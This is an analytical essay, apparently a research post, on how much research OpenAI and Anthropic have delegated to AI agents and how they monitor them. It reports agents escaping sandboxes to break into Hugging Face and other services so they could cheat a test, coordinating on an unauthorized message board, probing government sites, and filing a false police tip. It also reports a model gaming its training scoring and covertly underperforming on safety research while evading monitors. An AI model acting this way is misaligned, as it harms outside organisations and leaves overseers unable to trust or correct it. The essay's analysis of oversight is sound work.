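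Suppose an unnoticed error does damage equivalent to 30 hours of work, but the lab bears only 3 of those hours and other people bear the rest. The lab then loses 1.62 hours on average by delegating without a check, less than the 2.12 hours it would lose with one. The average total loss, including other people's, is 16.2 hours, for a task that a person could have done in 3. If the lab had to bear all the damage, it would do the work by hand. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make companies pay for the harm their agents do.

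Some agent failures harm the lab itself. When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI noticed that failure, but whether delegation benefits a lab depends on the failures it doesn't notice.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay also implies a limit to what self-interest can achieve. They concede that a company which has people approve every action can lose out to a competitor using a less safe method, so they expect companies to choose less burdensome controls. Some of those would change the numbers in the 3-hour example a lot. If a lab can easily reverse whatever an agent does, D is smaller. If software can prove that code meets its specification, checking takes less work and fewer failures get through. Both would help the lab and outsiders.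 But neither helps much when an agent reaches a false conclusion about which training method is best, because a lab can restore old code in minutes but can't recover the months it spent on the wrong idea.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recognize that market discipline can come too late. They write that a company might be so large and powerful that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, because the company might take civilization down with it. They see this mainly as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power. The self-driving companies' mistakes were small enough for the industry to survive them and for regulators to respond. But if a frontier lab's first very damaging mistake is irreversible, neither the lab nor its rivals will get the chance to learn from it.

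## How much research the labs have handed over so far

The labs' exposure to mistakes on that scale depends partly on how much research they have already handed over, and on whether it includes decisions as well as tasks. OpenAI published reports in June, September and November 2026 on its use of agents, and Anthropic released its own measurements in September. These records are good enough to test whether labs are delegating research fast, but much less useful for testing whether they are also delegating high-level decisions.

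### Running time and dollars at OpenAI

Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That is almost 25 hours of running time per person per day, which a researcher could reach by running four agents for a little over six hours each.

The average in the November report was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At their daily peak, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once. OpenAI may have calculated the two averages slightly differently, but use clearly grew a lot in a few months.

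An agent that spends eight hours making no progress adds as much running time as one that spends eight hours finding a serious bug. OpenAI also calls everyone in its research organization a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its count misses some of the tools they use. So the August figure means that agents put in about three quarters of the hours, but we can't conclude that they did three quarters of the research.

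OpenAI also values its agent use in dollars. The median researcher's use rose from more than $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October, while use at the 90th percentile rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. The 90th-percentile researcher used roughly ten times as much as the median researcher in both months, which suggests that the growth didn't come only from a few enthusiasts.

These figures use API prices, which OpenAI charges outside developers to run its models. Its own costs are presumably lower. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the total also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, or when a model or its software starts to behave differently. A researcher could double their daily figure without handing over anything new. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly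 every month* finds about the same growth rate as the August and October medians imply, but its estimate uses the same prices, so it could also rise without researchers handing over more work.

A survey in the November report comes closer to showing how much the researchers depend on their agents. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, as EconoTimes reports, 30% of its computing power. Kokotajlo's automated-coder milestone involves a similar trade, but the lab would give up all of its human software engineers. OpenAI's researchers are some way off that standard, and they might give up fewer colleagues if the choice were real.

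### Researchers, lawyers and support staff

Agents have also spread through the rest of OpenAI. Through August 2025, its average employee still did more than 90% of their AI work in the chatbot ChatGPT, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. By June 2026, Codex, the company's agent, produced over 85% of the average employee's AI output, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Engineers had switched by December 2025. The legal, finance and recruiting departments followed around April 2026 but switched much faster once they started.

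OpenAI also published how much the median active user's AI output grew in four departments between November 2025 and June 2026. The doubling times follow from those figures:

| Department | Growth over seven months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 56 times | 1.2 months |
| Customer support | 32 times | 1.4 months |
| Engineering | 27 times | 1.5 months |
| Legal | 13 times | 1.9 months |

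Even the slowest of these departments adopted agents much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor describe for the wider economy. OpenAI's lawyers, who don't build AI models, were only about four months behind its engineers. Research was the fastest, as we would expect if a lab gets agents working first where they matter most to it.

The figures for lawyers and recruiters, however, don't show how much of their work AI does. The average lawyer at OpenAI now gets more than 85% of their AI output from an agent instead of a chatbot, but might still write every contract without AI. The large multiples also depend on how little each department used AI at the start. Someone who used AI for two minutes a day in November and an hour a day in June has increased their use thirtyfold but still does most of the job without it.

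Some of the growth is work that nobody would otherwise have done, rather than work delegated to agents. More than a quarter of what Codex did for staff in business functions was engineering or coding. A recruiter who has an agent write a small program for sorting applications probably wouldn't have written one herself. The same may be true of a researcher who runs ten extra experiments because they are now so easy to set up. OpenAI's staff also have nearly free access to a product their employer sells, so other companies are unlikely to move this fast.

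### What agents finish without help

Success rates are more informative than running time. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, although people still had to step in during most of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

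OpenAI counted only the tasks whose outcome it could establish. That is reasonable, but it probably overstates the agents' success, because it is much easier to establish whether a crashed program now runs than whether an agent drew the right lesson from an ambiguous experiment. Redwood Research found that the judgment needed to draw such lessons was the biggest obstacle to automating its own projects.

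The November report has a stricter measure, the share of tasks that agents completed with no human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, and it cautioned that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, which could greatly affect the success rate. For example, agents that never improve might succeed at 60% of debugging tasks and 20% of tasks that involve writing new code. If researchers learned what to ask for, and debugging grew from 10% of the tasks in March to 65% in October, the overall success rate would rise from 24% to 46%. The real agents have certainly improved since March, so the change in tasks can't explain the whole rise, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much it explains.

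The self-interest argument also implies that a sensible lab would learn which tasks to give agents. Agents do far better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves finished models to users (25%). If researchers ask for more monitoring and less of this coding, they avoid many of the errors that make delegation not worthwhile.

The 46% is a share of only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, which are presumably easier than their work as a whole. It also doesn't measure how closely they checked the results. A researcher can leave an agent alone for three hours and then either read every line it wrote or only glance at the summary. OpenAI's classifier would count both cases as completed without help, although the agent has far more research autonomy in the second.

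### Who has the ideas

OpenAI sorted its agents' text by Epoch AI's task list and found that code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the text.

Counting text is a poor way to look for decisions, because decisions take few words. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens of code and then a 200-token note advising the team to drop an experiment, planning makes up about 0.1% of its output, but the note may matter more than all of the code. A human research director's decisions would also be a tiny share of what a lab writes in a year.

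OpenAI's interviews with its own researchers are better evidence. According to The Rundown AI's summary, the researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas OpenAI asked about for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

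These are recollections about a sample of ideas, and "helped to generate" could mean many things. Still, this is the clearest sign in OpenAI's figures that agents influence what goes into a core model, as well as helping to implement it. A person presumably decided whether to use each insight, but if agents keep supplying good ones, people will increasingly choose among ideas that agents have proposed.

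Agents are also replacing some conversations between researchers. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell. This is good for productivity, since agents are apparently excellent at this kind of troubleshooting, but it might also remove an informal check. A support team that hears the same complaint from ten people may realize that a shared system is faulty. If ten agents each work around the fault instead, it may go unfixed.

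In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says its measurements show that it has met this goal. Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans* describes the next goal, set for March 2028, as an automated AI researcher that would come up with research questions and run experiments with less supervision. OpenAI therefore plans to hand over part of the work of deciding what to study, although it intends people to keep supervising.

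### Anthropic's index and its monitors

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research Claude does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Claude led 26% of the work in August, according to an index Anthropic built to measure this.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from the work logs, chat messages and other documents that its staff produced in July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale. More than 90% of the work reached at least level 3,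 where AI does large chunks of the work under close direction.

Claude rated its own contribution, which could have made the result too high or too low. The scale also probably exaggerates how sudden the change was. Suppose an AI "leads" a task once it does 80% of the steps, and Claude did 70% of them in February and 85% in August. The index would move the whole task up a level, although Claude's share rose by only 15 percentage points. If many tasks were just below the threshold in February, a moderate improvement could take the total from under 1% to 26%.

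The index also weights each task by the human working time involved, so a decision that takes a manager an hour counts for very little next to a month of coding. The same is true when OpenAI counts text. The Rundown AI repeats one of Anthropic's examples, in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The index would be the same whether the engineer examined the fix for an hour or approved it within seconds.

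Anthropic has given figures for two automated systems that oversee AI agents. The first checks what agents are about to do and can block it. In August it covered more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 20,000 over the month. The second reads records of what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for a closer look, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

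So people on the monitoring side see about one in every 2,000 of the transcripts that a machine has already flagged for a second look. Engineers also read some of what their own agents produce, so this is far from all the human checking at Anthropic. Even so, the company is well into the stage where agents check other agents and people see mainly what the automated checks escalate. People could hardly check everything themselves at a billion decisions a month. At one second per decision, one person would need over 30 years of continuous work to review a single month's decisions.

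A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the blocking system misses most of the dangerous things they try. To find out which, a lab has to plant some bad behavior and see how much of it the system catches.

### What outsiders could see

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did about fifteen interviews, looked at internal data on AI use, staff numbers and computing power, and took no payment. They found that Anthropic's pace of improving its models had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which is indirect evidence about how much research it has delegated to AI. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when they used models from all developers.

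Even a precise estimate of the speedup would not show how Anthropic achieved it. A lab could double its pace by having agents write all the code under strict review, or by having them write somewhat less of it and letting them choose the experiments.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) might have helped settle this if Anthropic hadn't redacted so much of it. Anthropic said the removed material could speed up other AI developers. That reason is understandable, and it means competition makes it harder for the public to find out how much research a lab has handed over. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

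In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of July 2026 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

For Google DeepMind, Chan and colleagues cite its parent company, Alphabet, which said on an earnings call in early 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. This figure covers all of Google's software, from maps to advertising, so we can't compare it with Anthropic's index or OpenAI's success rates, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how Google DeepMind does research. Chan and colleagues also cite Demis Hassabis's 2025 forecast that AI could take over a researcher's job within a few years, which is close to OpenAI's timetable.

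### Measuring decisions and checks

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of research automation. Running time, spending and the share of code that AI writes mostly fall under their measures of how extensive the automation is. Several others would show more directly what agents decide and whether anyone checks their work.

They suggest that the people involved fill in a short survey whenever a lab makes a high-stakes decision, such as launching a large training run or deploying a model. Those people would report whether AI came up with the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, and how they oversaw the AI. Such a survey would have been a good follow-up to the remark about GPT-6.2 Astra. People at OpenAI still make the deployment decisions, but a person can make such a decision from a memo that an agent wrote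 about experiments that agents designed.

A lab could also publish a list of what its agents may do without approval. Under such a list, agents might be allowed to start an experiment on a hundred chips but need a named person's agreement for one on ten thousand. Chan and colleagues point out that practice can differ from the list, because managers grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them. With both the list and the survey, readers could see what the lab permits and what happens in practice.

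One proposal for measuring the oversight gap is for labs to take random samples of what agents produce, record how carefully each item was reviewed, and count the defects that turn up later. Suppose a lab finds serious defects in 1% of its agents' code changes one quarter and 3% the next. If reviewers were equally careful in both quarters, the agents' work now needs more oversight. But if the lab halved its reviewing, the extra defects may be ones that reviewers used to catch.

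Figures for time spent on review are also missing. If each OpenAI researcher spent two hours a day checking agents' work, each agent-workday would get about 39 minutes of review at 3.1 agent-workdays per person, but only 21 minutes at 5.7. Review time per agent-workday would fall by nearly half, even though the researchers spent as long checking as before. Whether this matters depends on how much better the agents and the automated checks have become, which a sample of defects found later would help to show.

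Finally, a lab can instruct an agent to sabotage experiments or insert hidden weaknesses into code in a copy of the lab's real working environment, then report the share of attempts that its systems catch. This would make Anthropic's rate of one blocked action in 47,000 easier to interpret.

One drawback is that the labs would collect most of these measures themselves. Chan and colleagues mention that a company might understate how much it has automated for fear of government intervention, and that researchers might not want to admit how much an AI contributed to their decisions. Outside checks would help, and Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them the kind of access its internal risk teams have. OpenAI wants the law to require labs to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

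OpenAI seems to be putting more people on safety. Contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, grew by 77% between January and September, and EconoTimes reports that this was the largest absolute increase of any research area tracked. OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, staff moving from other areas, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. Much of this work is research rather than checking agents. By comparison, the value of the median researcher's agent use roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October.

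### Restraint or a limit of the agents

Agents at both labs now routinely complete assigned tasks, but running unattended for days is less established. OpenAI's agents finish only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, so they probably still rarely work for several days without attention. By June, the heaviest 1% of Codex users at OpenAI had agents working a combined total of more than 60 hours a day, but they did this by running many at once.

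Agents check other agents' work on a large scale at Anthropic. They have also chosen experiments in particular projects, and some OpenAI researchers credit them with ideas for a core model. Both companies say that people still decide the important questions. People set the priorities at OpenAI, and Anthropic found no kind of research that Claude does entirely by itself. Labs are therefore delegating research fast but have mostly not delegated high-level decisions so far, although agents supply more and more of the material on which people base those decisions.

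People might still be setting the research priorities because the labs are being careful, or because the agents aren't yet good enough at it. If the labs are being careful, they will likely keep some decisions for people even after agents can make them well. If the agents' ability is the limit, labs will hand over each kind of decision about as soon as agents can make it well.

Most of the evidence fits the explanation that people still control the research questions because the agents aren't good enough at choosing them. OpenAI's researchers complain about the agents' judgment and don't mention any rule that stopped them from using a good proposal. When Codex had valuable ideas about pretraining, the researchers apparently used them. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experiments, the agents did all the engineering but handled open-ended questions badly. A lab would also be unlikely to set a date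 for automating part of its people's control over research questions if it saw that control as a permanent safeguard.

OpenAI's researchers give agents work on the code that serves models, even though the agents complete only a quarter of those tasks unaided, because a person can usually see that the code doesn't work and step in. A bad choice of research direction is much harder to notice and may waste months. By the lab's own standard, it therefore makes sense to hand over unreliable coding long before unreliable planning, so OpenAI's decision to do so needn't reflect any special concern for society.

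OpenAI has also shown some signs of restraint. It writes that rapid recursive self-improvement isn't necessarily something it should pursue, and that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely. It also paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, which set back its research somewhat. OpenAI will therefore sometimes give up speed, but it might still let agents set priorities if they became good at it.

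A lab could make such a commitment credible by stating in advance which decisions it will keep for people, however capable its agents become, and what evidence would make it reconsider. Otherwise, we will learn which explanation is right only when agents' judgment becomes as good as their coding, and that may be hard to detect. Chan and colleagues warn that if one human task holds back an otherwise automated process, automating that task could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the measured level of automation. Choosing what to work on takes up little of a lab's time and very little of its text, so OpenAI could hand that choice over to agents entirely and its published figures would hardly change.

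## What labs did when their agents went wrong

Self-interest will lead a lab to check its agents properly only if their mistakes affect the lab soon and in ways it can recognize. Several agent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic became public in 2026, and both companies have described how they noticed the failures and what they stopped doing afterward. Most of what we know comes from the labs, but their accounts are unusually detailed.

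### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and use weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it had reduced the models' usual safeguards for these tests and intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions. Over several days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. No person had told them to do this. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

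OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behavior: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company and took no payment. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to share discoveries and assign each other work, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

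The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had a task that couldn't be solved in the intended way, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scoring worked. Agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most of those active on the board at the time joined anyway, because they expected it to help them cheat and were inclined to help their peers. They gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI found that most already had the answer they needed and were trying to get past a check that its scoring program didn't make.

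Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents ran programs on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected its own customers' data or its products. It did disrupt OpenAI's research, but much of the harm fell on other organizations.

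This incident is better evidence about how labs check their agents than about what happens when they trust agents with a job, because the agents were taking a test, not doing research for OpenAI. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some run for days. It already had monitors that read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it didn't use those monitors on these tests.

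### Ten weeks of warnings

An agent left the first note for other agents on May 12. Later that month, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the next problem didn't realize how significant this was. On July 4, the agents were so active that they crashed an internal service. OpenAI's security team blocked a route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, and the company restarted the tests. By July 8, the agents were online and exchanging messages again.

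Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's own alert, about suspicious activity inside OpenAI, came three days later. Its agents had caused that activity too, and while looking into it, OpenAI's investigators made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20, almost ten weeks after the first note.

The July 4 outage is the event in this history that fits the self-interest argument least well. The agents' misbehavior harmed OpenAI, which noticed at once and acted within a day. But it treated the outage as a security fault and fixed the fault. The earlier break-even accounting assumes that a lab harmed by an error will trace it to the agents and trust them less. OpenAI had the information to do that in late May, but the people making the decision didn't have it.

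Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for the expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. That is about double the share that the AI Futures Project's figures imply for the fictional OpenBrain, and OpenAI accepted it while racing other labs. This counts against the premise that safe checking takes more resources than a racing lab is willing to commit, at least after a scare.

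Over a year, the 20% for monitoring adds up to about ten weeks of the monitored models' computing, whereas the main pause after the incident lasted two weeks. On that crude comparison, a purely selfish lab would have chosen it beforehand only if it expected the monitoring to prevent at least about five such pauses a year. The true threshold is probably lower, because the comparison leaves out staff time, damage to OpenAI's reputation and the training that stayed on hold for longer. Hugging Face would have wanted the monitoring even if it wasn't worthwhile for OpenAI.

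The outside investigation didn't assess whether OpenAI's repairs were good enough, because OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, analyze most of it. Nobody had checked the agents in the attack closely enough, and about 5% of them were copies of this same model. Wijk and colleagues caught a number of errors in the analysis, expected that there were others, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. They still deferred to it substantially, without being able to check its work closely enough, because they couldn't have finished in time otherwise.

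### Where the computing went

On July 20, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which runs model-written programs in closed-off environments, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit the new rules. Some research resumed under those rules, but in late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

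OpenAI imposed further restrictions on August 7, this time because it had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. It required Astra to run in more secure environments. In the following week, according to OpenAI, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

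Those three percentages are enough to work out the relative amounts. With Astra's allocation just before the restrictions set at 100, they come to roughly:

| Models | Before | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 100 | 41 | −59 |
| All others | 293 | 343 | +50 |
| Total | 393 | 384 | −9 |

So the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers moving training and experiments to other models, and some researchers told the company they had found other uses for computing power they could no longer devote to Astra.

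People who expect self-interest to restrain the labs can point out that OpenAI held back its most advanced models while its rivals could keep working, and that it says this caused great cost and delays. The August restrictions are especially good evidence for their view, because OpenAI acted on what Astra might be able to do, before Astra had caused an incident of its own. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that no lab will accept falling behind.

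People who worry about racing can point to the last row of the table. A lab that gives up 2% of its computing for reinforcement learning hasn't shown that it would accept falling behind. Much of what researchers learn on an older model presumably carries over to the next one, so a restriction on a single model may slow the lab's research much less than it slows work on that model.

The lost Astra work must have been worth something, though, because OpenAI had chosen to use the computing for it rather than for older models. Most of the Astra experiments between July 20 and August 6 tested new safety and security measures, so the August restrictions may have interrupted some safety work. The 2% also covers only the effect of the August restrictions, because the table starts after the July shutdown, when OpenAI had already cut back.

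A lab that can reassign its computing also loses less by pausing, so it is more likely to pause. Moving work to weaker models may even be the right response if the danger comes mainly from the most capable model, but it doesn't slow the race.

### The second pause

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the summer pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that the important thing was for labs to take as long as they needed to meet reasonable safety standards. By her standard, OpenAI resumed too early.

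In late September, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI had again halted training of its latest models. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that agents had also escaped a secure test environment the weekend before, and that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

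OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again as AI developed. The White House wasn't forcing OpenAI to stop, and President Trump told reporters the US wouldn't be "putting on brakes". Lawmakers, however, were pressing the labs to slow down.

OpenAI stopped training twice in three months after its agents got out of control. The latest incident was also the second time a repair had failed, after the one in early July. The lab may have been learning from its mistakes, but it was doing so after the fact, and other organizations kept having to deal with the consequences.

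The pauses applied to the training and testing of new models. They don't seem to have reduced how much research OpenAI handed to agents. Researchers' use of agents kept growing rapidly between August and October, despite the second pause, and OpenAI was still reporting heavy use in November. Use might have grown faster without the new restrictions. Still, OpenAI responded to uncontrolled agents mainly by limiting what they could access and monitoring them more closely, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

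### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company came across it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

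Anthropic took around seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into someone else's system. It might have taken longer if a rival hadn't made a public disclosure and an outside evaluator hadn't been waiting for the files. The incident had evidently done Anthropic too little harm for the company to notice. The episode also shows that labs can learn from each other's internal failures, but only if the lab that had the failure talks about it, as OpenAI did not with the German wiki page.

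Anthropic also slowed down, mostly before September. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes a pause in outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and a shorter pause in the company's own tests. Anthropic also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks and the program that scores them. By the end of August, most of the reinforcement learning was running again, but some high-risk environments remained on hold. Anthropic didn't say how much computing it moved to other work, so we can't compare that amount with OpenAI's.

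In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting data that a site had restricted or charged for, and evading the limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

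Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. That is a broad restriction for failures that did so little harm, so a lab doesn't need a disaster to act. Anthropic also gave up fairly little. Tests become less realistic without the live web, but Claude can still write code and analyze experiments for Anthropic's researchers.

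### Worse work on safety research

All of those failures left evidence on somebody else's computer. An agent that quietly does a bad job leaves much less evidence, and in 2026 OpenAI discovered that one of its models was quietly doing a bad job on some safety research.

OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test with matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as work to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as capabilities work. It didn't say that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

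The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some safety research looks bad out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitors so that researchers can improve the monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. This makes the behavior easier to understand, but a poor result looks like an honest failure. If the model had openly refused, the researcher would have known to find another way. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

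A researcher would be unlikely to notice this in their own work, because agents fail at most tasks this hard anyway. If each item were an independent trial, a lab would need roughly 500 graded items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual significance level. The researcher would also need to know how the agent would have done on the same task with a different label, which nobody sees in ordinary use.

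If results grew in proportion to effort, the lab would have to put 60% more agent time into safety research to make up for the gap. A lab that didn't do so wouldn't fall behind its rivals, because its capabilities research would continue at full speed. But its safety research would lag, which would worsen the imbalance that Cotra expects from competition. Market pressure does little to correct this, because the lost work would mostly have benefited other people.

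METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents in July. OpenAI reported that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their reasoning when testers told them to. It still released Astra, which it judged less likely overall than Sol to break safety and security rules.

### What it takes for a lab to stop

OpenAI's longest halts followed break-ins that made the news, but both labs have also held back over failures that harmed no one outside the lab.

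OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored limited access after adding new tests, more training and monitoring of the model's work over a whole task. This is the clearest case of a lab temporarily taking back work from an agent that its own staff were using.

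Anthropic had acted on its own findings months before the summer's incidents. In February it threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun to game its scoring. In April it froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month, after staff began producing environments faster than they could vet them. During the freeze, it found problems in over 10% of the environments. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

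Customers would probably not have noticed these subtle faults for a long time, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to care, because a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks is a worse product. It later tested how far the effects might extend by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed environments from its real work. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to score well. Anthropic suspects that the cleanup prevented more severe incidents, and that the flaws it missed contributed to the incidents that did occur.

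In each of these cases, somebody at the lab recognized a specific behavior as a problem, had the authority to act, and knew what to switch off. Public harm makes the first two more likely, because executives can't overlook a break-in that another company has announced. Labs can act without public harm, but they then depend on their own checks, which can fail even when the monitoring works. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed environments that the automated monitors had correctly flagged, which kept flawed environments in training longer. OpenAI's warning in late May reached a team but not the leaders who later restarted the tests.

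A lab has much less to switch off when the problem is weak safety research like Astra's. The lab could stop giving Astra such tasks, but the poor work is spread thinly across many projects, most of which would have had disappointing results anyway. The same is true when an agent chooses slightly worse experiments or reads too much into a result. A lab that hands over research should worry about these failures most, and in the public record so far they have led to studies but not to any agent being shut down.

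OpenAI has since changed how it responds to the most severe alerts from its monitors. Staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so a warning like the one in May should be much harder to ignore. The change won't help with an agent whose work is merely worse than it could have been, because such work wouldn't set off an alert.

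## Whether rivalry or usefulness sets the pace

OpenAI's researchers kept giving agents more work in the summer of 2026, even while the company held back its newest models. According to Fortune, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, about a week after OpenAI restricted its work on Astra. Agents can evidently spread through a lab even when it isn't going as fast as it can.

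Labs would want useful agents even if they had no competitors. So to show that rivalry causes labs to delegate too much, we need evidence that it makes them delegate more, or check the agents' work less, than they would without it.

### What a rival adds to the cost of delay

Competition probably affects how much labs check the work of AI agents more than whether they use them. An agent that saves a researcher two days is useful even if no other lab has one. But checking its work can delay the next model, and a delay hurts a lab much more when its customers can go elsewhere.

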